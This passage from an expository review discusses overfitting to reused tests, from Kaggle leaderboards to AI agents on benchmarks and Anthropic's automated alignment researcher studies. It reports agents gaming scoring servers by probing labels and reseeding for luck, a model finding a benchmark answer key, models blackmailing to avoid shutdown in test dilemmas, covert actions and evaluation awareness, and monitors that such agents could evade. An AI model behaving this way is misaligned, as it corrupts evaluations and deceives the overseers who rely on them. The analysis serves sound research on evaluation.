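The attacks show that entrants can overfit to public scores, but in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) found little sign that real competitors did so. They compared scores on the public and private parts of the test in 120 Kaggle classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Entrants saw only the public scores while working, so any overfitting to them should have appeared as a drop in scores on the private part.

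In most competitions the two scores agreed closely. Differences were slightly clearer among the top submissions, where overfitting would be most likely, but any effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy.

The exceptions usually had an explanation other than reuse. In a competition on decoding brain recordings, the host split the test by person, so the public and private items came from different people. Another competition had only 400 public and 100 private items. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that a mismatch between data sets may be a more pressing problem than reuse, and they question whether limiting reuse makes machine learning more reliable.

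The second point goes further than the study's evidence. Kaggle limits how often entrants may submit, so its competitions cannot show what would happen without a limit. The 1,785 submissions in the photo competition came from about 200 teams, or roughly nine each. The study is strong evidence that people trying to solve the problem under rules like these seldom overfit a reasonably large test.

### Why ordinary use does less harm

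One reason is that most people use the leaderboard only to pick their best attempt. On 4,000 items, the best of 1,000 random lists would score about 52.6%, compared with about 61% for the majority vote. To get the larger inflation, an entrant has to combine the chance successes of hundreds of submissions, which someone with a real model has little reason to do. Blum and Hardt add that analysts who only check whether a new attempt scores well above the previous best are effectively running the Ladder themselves.

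Competitors' models also tend to make the same mistakes. If two models agree on 98% of the items, only the other 2% can determine which scores higher, so chance has less effect on their ranking. Blum and Hardt saw this in the photo competition, where the top 50 submissions' scores rose and fell together across different splits of the private items.

A third explanation is that successful methods are short to describe. A researcher may have seen thousands of scores, but the method they settle on might be a standard network with a particular learning rate and a few familiar adjustments. There are far fewer such descriptions than possible sets of predictions, and most contain no information about the particular test items. By the reasoning behind Gallego's bound, having fewer possible outcomes limits how much the score can be inflated.

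### Agents that train models

AI agents now do this kind of work themselves, and they can make many more attempts than a person can. On MLE-bench, a benchmark built from Kaggle competitions, the agent trains a model on the data it receives, and the evaluator scores the model on a hidden test. As *MARS* (2026) explains, an agent that gets no separate validation set has to make one from the data it receives, and then uses the validation score to improve its model.

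In a 2025 experiment by Toledo and colleagues, cited in *AIRA_2* (2026), the share of competitions in which agents earned a medal rose by 9 to 13 percentage points when the final submission was the one with the best test score instead of the best validation score. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap to agents gaming their reported scores and to reuse of the validation set. It adds that bugs can also inflate validation scores.

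This is evidence that validation scores are an unreliable guide, but the 9 to 13 points do not measure overfitting, because choosing by the test score would help even without any overfitting. Among ten equally good models, one will score highest on the test by luck, and an evaluator who can see the test scores will pick it, so some of the extra medals come from luck.

*FML-bench* (2026) measures the gap between an agent's improvements on validation and test data, but reports the size of the gap without its sign. Gaps of +3 and −3 points on two tasks average zero with the sign and 3 without it, so a large average may reflect noise or tests of unequal difficulty.

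In *MLS-Bench* (2026), agents try to invent better machine-learning methods, and evaluators also score those methods under conditions the agents did not work with. For most models, the gap between scores under familiar and unfamiliar conditions was smaller at the final submission than at the first. The gap should have grown if the agents had mainly been fitting the feedback. But the agents usually failed to match the best human methods, so this is evidence only about modest improvements.

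The most direct test is in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026). The researchers had Claude Opus agents train models on eight datasets, including images, text and census records, with up to several hundred attempts. The agents saw each model's validation score but never the validation examples. To check whether the gains were real, the researchers also scored the models on a separate holdout set that the agents never used. The validation and holdout scores stayed close throughout on all eight datasets.

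The researchers then replaced the numerical score with a single bit indicating whether the new model was the best so far. Agents with this feedback did as well as before, or slightly better. In five classification tasks with at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, validation and holdout scores differed by 0 to 1.9 percentage points. An evaluator could therefore give agents much less information without making their models much worse.

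They also tested whether successful methods can be described briefly. A fresh agent received a description of at most 32 tokens (a few dozen words) and the training data, but no validation scores. In 38 of 41 cases, its validation result was within 5% of the original agent's or better.

The reassuring result from Kaggle seems to hold for agents that see only scores, at least on large validation sets like the ones in this study, which had 5,000 examples or more. If 100 equally good models were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, the highest-scoring one would score about 1.4 percentage points above its true accuracy on 5,000 examples and about 7 points above it on 200. An agent that makes its own small validation set is therefore much less protected from this error. We also cannot tell from a few hundred attempts what happens when research agents may submit without limit.

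The reassurance fails when agents can access the validation data. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. They also made overfitting easier in several tasks by shrinking the validation set or adding wrong labels. The validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result at 38 of 102 checkpoints, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples. The experiment changed the access and the instructions together, so it can't show which mattered more. Unlike in the leaderboard attack, the agents did not need to infer anything from scores.

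A fresh agent could not reproduce these false gains from a short description. Given up to 128 tokens of instructions and no validation data, it fell short of the original at all 38 overfitted checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64. Evaluators can use this test to check a suspicious result when they have no clean test left, though they have to train the model again. It cannot detect contamination from pretraining, because the fresh agent is a copy of the same model and would have memorised the same answers.

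## Two experiments with automated alignment researchers

A research agent can score well on one task without cheating, using a method that is useless on the next. An evaluator can check for this by applying the finished method to a different dataset or model, which is called adjacent-task transfer. Two experiments at Anthropic in 2026 used this check on alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. In both, Claude agents invented training methods, tried them on other models and revised them based on the scores, while the researchers withheld some of the tests from the agents.

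### Learning from a weaker teacher

The April experiment was about weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the teacher and one with 4 billion as the student. In the main task, a model reads two replies to the same chat message and predicts which one is better. The teacher labels the training examples, sometimes wrongly, and the student learns from those labels.

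The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. The research group EleutherAI writes it as

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak),

where "weak" is the teacher's score on the test, "student" is the strong model's score after learning from the teacher, and "ceiling" is the score the strong model would reach if it learned from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that is right 75% of the time has recovered 15 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.75. A student that copies the teacher perfectly, mistakes included, has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse than the teacher, at 55%, has a PGR of −0.25.

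Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR on the chat task was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and reached 0.97. The agents used about 800 hours in total and cost roughly $18,000. The two scores are not a close comparison of skill, because the people were adjusting existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had many more hours.

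The 0.97 also needs checking because of how the agents obtained it. They never saw the test labels, but while working they could send predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked and receive the PGR each time, so the test was a visible one. Some of the test examples came from different collections than the training examples, which usually makes a test harder to overfit. That helped less here because the agents' score covered those examples too. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the repeated scoring turned their test set into a validation set.

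### Mathematics, code and a production model

For a stricter test, the researchers applied two of the methods that the agents had developed on chat data to two other tasks. In one, a model judges whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, and in the other, whether a program is correct. The researchers could change a method's settings for the new data but could not add or remove parts. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the results.

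| PGR | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Best method on the chat task | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second-best method | 0.75 | Worse than the teacher |

The best method's results are good evidence that the agents had found something useful beyond the chat test. It recovered nearly all of the gap in mathematics and about twice as much of the gap in code as the best human-tuned method did, which a method that had only fitted the chat test would be unlikely to do.

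The retuning makes the test easier, though. Someone who needs weak-to-strong supervision has no correct labels, so they can't choose settings by calculating the PGR. If the researchers chose the settings that gave the best PGR on the new tasks, the figures are higher than such a person should expect. They are better evidence that the method's design transfers than that anyone could apply it to a new task and get 0.94.

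The researchers traced the second-best method's failure on code to its heavy reliance on the predictions the strong model makes before any training, which are much weaker on code than on mathematics. A transfer test on mathematics alone would not have revealed this failure.

Something similar happened when Wen and colleagues tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. The method is meant to correct the teacher's labels before the student learns from them. The untrained student is first prompted to pick the better reply, with several wordings and both orders of the replies. Its answer is then combined with the teacher's label to make a new label, using an estimate of how often the teacher is wrong on similar examples. The student is trained on the new labels, and the correction is repeated with the trained student's predictions.

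Suppose the teacher picks reply A, and on examples like this it picks the better reply 70% of the time. The untrained student gives A only a 20% chance of being better. The weights are 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for A and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for B, so the new label gives A a probability of 0.14/0.38, or about 37%, and favours B over the teacher's choice. If the student had given A a 50% chance, the new label would give A 70%, which only repeats the teacher's choice.

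On Sonnet 4, the best version of this method improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The researchers found that the model's preferences between the two replies were too weak to correct many labels, as in the case where the student has no preference. They suspect they asked in the wrong way, because they made the model choose A or B with a single token, and it might have shown clearer preferences if it could reason first. They also conclude more generally that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models they were developed on, and work elsewhere only if those features are present.

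Some reports make this failure sound broader than it was. Anthropic's summary calls the tested method the agents' "most effective", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes it as the winning method. According to the technical report, it had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, well below the best method's 0.97. The researchers tried only one idea on Sonnet 4, so the study includes no production test of the method that transferred to mathematics and code. The trial shows that a method can do well on two small models and add nothing to a large one, but it is weak evidence about the agents' methods in general.

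### Shortcuts that work on new data too

Another reason Wen and colleagues developed the methods on chat data was that the agents found ways to get the right labels on mathematics and code without learning from the teacher.

In the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct. If six of ten proposed solutions give 42, a program can mark those six as correct without checking their reasoning. In the code task, agents wrote and ran tests for the programs they were supposed to judge. They also worked out which solutions probably came from the same language model, and which of these groups contained more correct solutions.

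These shortcuts are a problem for held-out tests because they also worked on the out-of-distribution data, which the researchers had taken from other sources or from harder problems. They probably worked there because they depend on how the researchers built the task. Correct solutions to a mathematics problem agree with each other and wrong ones often don't, whichever competition the problem comes from. The shortcut therefore still works on new problems in the same form, and exposing it takes a different kind of task, such as judging chat replies, where there is no answer to count.

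This objection applies less to the transfer results in the table. The methods came from the chat task and the researchers did not allow new parts, so nobody could add a step that counted answers.

Other shortcuts used the scoring server. Some agents trained the same method many times with different random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Others changed their prediction for one example at a time and used the change in the score to infer the correct label, as a Kaggle entrant can with a public leaderboard. None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that used hacks.

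Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions stopped the hacks only when the limit was very low, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. At any limit that still allowed normal research, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. A limit also doesn't prevent agents from counting answers or running programs, which they can do without contacting the server. Wen and colleagues recommend using several datasets during the search and testing the finished ideas on new ones.

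### Ten alignment failures

The August experiment followed that advice. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection (obeying commands hidden in a document the model is processing). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and the agents were not allowed to copy answers from Claude or any larger model.

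For each failure, the agents tried to raise the target model's scores on three to five visible benchmarks. They knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test examples. They also had to submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they couldn't discover the labels by changing one answer at a time.

The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves,

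closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect score. This resembles PGR, but the ceiling is perfection instead of what the same model could do with correct labels. A method's overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is about 0.57, but the geometric mean is (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.4. If the third benchmark doesn't improve at all, the overall score is zero.

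This is stricter than the geometric mean in the GPU kernel study, which averaged speeds that stay above zero even when a kernel gets slower. Here the scores are improvements, so a method has to improve on every benchmark to score above zero.

### How far away the hidden benchmarks were

For each failure, the researchers also hid one benchmark in files that the agents' accounts could not read. Some of these hidden benchmarks resemble the visible ones much more closely than others do.

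| Failure | Some of the visible tests | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Power seeking | Choices in a set of text-adventure games | Other games from the same collection |
| Privacy violation | Privacy cases, including part of one benchmark | The part of that benchmark about European data protection law |
| Hallucination | Making only claims that a source supports | Checking whether summaries are consistent with their sources |
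| Prompt injection | Commands hidden in text | Commands hidden in the output of software tools that the model uses |

The power-seeking and privacy tests are close to tests on unseen inputs, while the prompt-injection test is closer to a test of transfer to an adjacent task. For each of the ten failures, the method with the highest visible score beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. If the methods had no effect on hidden benchmarks, ten improvements out of ten would be as unlikely as tossing ten heads in a row, about one in a thousand. The improvements are therefore very unlikely to be luck, though beating an untrained model is a low bar.

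Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score on the visible benchmarks, depending on the failure. For deception, they closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for proposals from six human researchers. In all, 28 people with experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, and the best agent method scored higher than the best human idea on each one.

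The people had up to eight hours for each idea but could not use a score to revise it. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods, and Chen and colleagues note that picking the highest of so many noisy scores inflates it. They therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The result better supports the claim that automated trial and error is cheap and productive on problems with good benchmarks.

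### A loose check on side effects

A model can look safer because it has become less capable, so the researchers also ran every trained model on general tests of academic knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and following instructions (IFEval). They rejected a method if the 95% confidence interval for its score on any of these tests was entirely below the interval for the untrained model.

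This check could miss large losses. With 200 IFEval items, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so two intervals stop overlapping only when the scores differ by about 13 points. A direct test of the difference would need a drop of only about 9 points.

The IFEval score fell under the winning methods for all ten failures, and in five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. All ten methods passed the check, but some would probably have failed a direct test. Here too, ten results in the same direction are unlikely to be luck, although they are not fully independent because they share the same prompts and some start from the same model. Chen and colleagues accept that their check rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged. Their claim that the methods largely preserve general capability seems generous for instruction following, although scores on the other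 two tests mostly held up.

### When a hidden test is used to choose

The researchers chose one method for each failure to test further, on larger models and in simulated conversations. They took the methods with the best visible scores and picked the one that did best on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues point out that this made the hidden benchmark a validation set for that choice.

Part of the highest-scoring method's lead may be due to luck. If three methods each have a true score of 70% and independent errors on a benchmark of 200 items, about the average size in this study, the highest of their scores will be about 2.7 points too high on average. That is small compared with many of the improvements here. The ten-out-of-ten result doesn't have this problem because it uses the method with the highest visible score, regardless of how that method scored on the hidden benchmark.

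The test on larger models is only partly independent of how the methods were chosen. The researchers retrained models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals and found that the gains persisted, but they measured them on the same hidden benchmarks they had used to choose the methods. This still went better than the attempt on Sonnet 4, perhaps because the methods had to work on several benchmarks from the start, or because the jump in size was smaller.

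### Petri audits

The simulated conversations are a more independent test. They use Petri, a tool in which one language model, the auditor, invents a situation and talks to the model under test, and a judge then scores the conversation. According to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a later version of the study, the instructions describe the failure and tell the auditor to invent a new scenario instead of reusing a known template. The judge scores the worst behaviour anywhere in the conversation from 1 to 10, with lower scores being safer. For harmful requests, 1 means a clear refusal and 8 or more means concrete help.

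The researchers ran audits of one, three and five turns and did not use the results to choose the methods. The chosen methods scored better than the untrained models on almost every failure and audit length. This is stronger evidence than the hidden benchmarks provide, because each audit uses newly invented situations and shares no questions with any benchmark. But Claude models did the research, conducted the audits and judged them, so a blind spot shared by all three would not show up in the scores.

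For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different places in the ranking by visible score.

| Method's place in the visible ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Better than about 10% | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the ranking already achieve nearly all of the improvement in the audits. Moving from the middle to the top raised the visible score without clearly making the model safer in conversation. Overfitting to the visible benchmarks would produce this pattern, but so would audits too noisy to detect small gains. The margin of error for deception is about 0.6 points, and the comparison includes only four methods per failure, so the researchers leave the question open.

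Every method in the table had a positive visible score, so it had improved on all the visible benchmarks for the failure it targeted. Yet the lowest-ranked method for deception made the model significantly worse in the audits than no training.

### What happens with a single visible benchmark

To test whether using several visible benchmarks had made a difference, Chen and colleagues then repeated the prompt-injection search with only one benchmark as the goal. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On the two prompt-injection benchmarks in the comparison that the agents had not worked on, it closed 2.0% of one gap and widened the other by 11.9%.

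They repeated the experiment on a larger scale with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training. Three teams of eight agents each worked on a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the three benchmarks. When the researchers scored each team's winner on the three tests its team had not used, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

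These runs are some of the clearest evidence that a high score on hidden items can fail to transfer. The agents never saw a test example, so they could not have memorised any, yet they found methods that worked on one benchmark and hardly anywhere else. Hiding the items protected that benchmark's score from memorisation but did not make the score a good measure of the behaviour the benchmark was named after.

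The jailbreak runs also show one way this happens. A model can do well on a test of harmful requests by refusing nearly everything, so the researchers also tested harmless requests and rejected methods that made the model refuse too many of them. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80% of the gap and the accepted ones 29%. In the worst case, a model complied with only 6% of the harmless requests, when the required minimum was 58%.

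### When the audit becomes the goal

Petri is a held-out test only as long as nobody optimises for it. In three further runs, Chen and colleagues had agents optimise for it directly. The agents trained models of 32 and 72 billion parameters for a week each, and tried to improve ten kinds of behaviour in the audits at once.

In the run with the smaller model, the method with the highest overall score got 48 out of 100. The researchers rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests, and the best method that passed their checks scored 21.6. Most of the other rejections in both runs were for the same reason. An evaluator who looked only at the audit's safety scores would have picked a much less helpful model.

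In the remaining run, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a commercial model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours, and the best one closed 65% of the gap in the Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had the full training, closed 72%.

This result is much better than the 0.5 points on Sonnet 4, but the 65% is a visible score, the best of more than 50 on the measure that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve. In the Sonnet 4 trial, the researchers brought in a finished method from elsewhere. No comparable trial shows whether the new training data would help on a test that Sonnet 5 had not used, or whether its benefit would survive the further training that a commercial model receives. Chen and colleagues say they did not test whether their gains last through extensive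 reinforcement learning on other tasks.

The researchers also used a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for cheating, and it found some in 39 of the 1,601 records of the agents' work on the ten separate failures. In 26 of these, the agent had retrained the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its failure, and the researchers selected none of them. The monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, so it would be less likely to catch an agent that hid its intentions. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating in this study but says this might not be true of future models.

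### Training on situations like the test

Human researchers can make the same mistake as the agents that worked on a single benchmark. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened in Anthropic's safety training. Earlier tests had put models in fictional dilemmas where they could protect themselves or reach a goal by doing something clearly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 did the wrong thing in 22% of these tests.

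The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well. The rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the examples also explained why the AI chose to behave well, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data. But this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit of a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect without making it much less common.

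They then tried training data that looks quite different, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the model gives a thoughtful answer. The model has no dilemma of its own and takes no action. This data reduced misbehaviour in the original tests just as much, with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. The resulting model also did better in the separate audit.

The same low rate therefore means different things for the two models. For the model trained on dilemmas, the test resembles the training examples, so the low rate shows mainly that it learned to handle dilemmas of that type. The other model was trained on giving advice, and its training included nothing like the test, so its low rate is evidence that the training changed its behaviour more generally. Whether a test counts as held out depends on the model's training data as well as on who has seen the questions.

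However, unfamiliar training data is not enough to produce good behaviour. The researchers had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's principles for Claude. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, barely lower than before any training. The content of the advice seems to have mattered most, and the result is convincing because the advice was unlike the test.

Anthropic's commercial models provide a rougher comparison. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. It still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them. The two models differ in many other ways, so the experiments with Sonnet 4 are better evidence of the cause.

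### When a model recognises a test

In all these tests, a question the model has never seen may still look like a test question, and a model that recognises it as one may behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, May 2026) calls this difference the evaluation differential and defines it as the rate of a behaviour in situations that look like tests minus its rate in situations that look like ordinary use. In the paper's example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the developer accepts up to 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25%, so the model passes the test but exceeds the developer's limit in practice.

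They also prove that an evaluator can't detect the differential from an average score. Suppose half of the situations look like tests and half look like ordinary use. One model behaves well in every situation that looks like a test and badly in all the others. Another behaves well in half of each kind. Both behave well in 50% of cases, so an evaluator who sees only that figure can't tell them apart, however many cases it covers. Most benchmarks give the evaluator even less information, because all their items look like tests.

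There is good evidence that models recognise tests. In one case that Vishwarupe and colleagues discuss, Claude Opus 4.6 was answering questions from BrowseComp, a web research benchmark. It inferred from the form of the questions that they came from a benchmark, identified which one, then found and used the answer key. In another case, Anthropic's researchers examined models' internal activity and found signs that the model recognised an evaluation in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of a set of tests for destructive actions in code. The figure for conversations with real users was under 1%.

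A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. For example, it might notice that a programming problem comes from a benchmark and still solve it in the usual way. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore say the differential for SWE-bench Verified is undetermined.

The best evidence of an effect on behaviour comes from work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. They trained models not to act covertly against their instructions. In tests, covert actions became rarer, but the models also became more aware of being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being tested, and rarer when they introduced it. So at least part of the improvement depended on the models' awareness of the test. It is still unclear how much of the improvement would remain in ordinary use, which also differs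 from a test in other ways.

In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes more recent figures from Anthropic's automated audits. In 43% of the audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI judge concluded from the model's internal activity that the model had recognised a test and that this had influenced something it did. For three earlier models, the figures were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about the size or direction of the effect. Without that information, readers cannot tell whether the audits make the model look safer than it is, or by how much.

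Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that evaluators repeat the same tasks in a setting made to resemble ordinary use, compare the results, and then remove possible clues that it is a test one at a time to see which ones matter. They apply this scheme only to published cases and have not yet measured a difference in results themselves. The scheme also depends on how realistic the second setting is. People can check whether they can tell the two settings apart, but a model may notice clues that people miss. Some tasks exist only as tests, so they have no ordinary version to compare with.

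In their runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues tried to guard against this problem by rejecting any method that made the model show more awareness of being tested, according to a judge that read the audit conversations. This should catch a model that mentions its suspicions, but it is much less likely to catch one that recognises the test without mentioning it. The studies of internal activity suggest that unmentioned recognition is more common.
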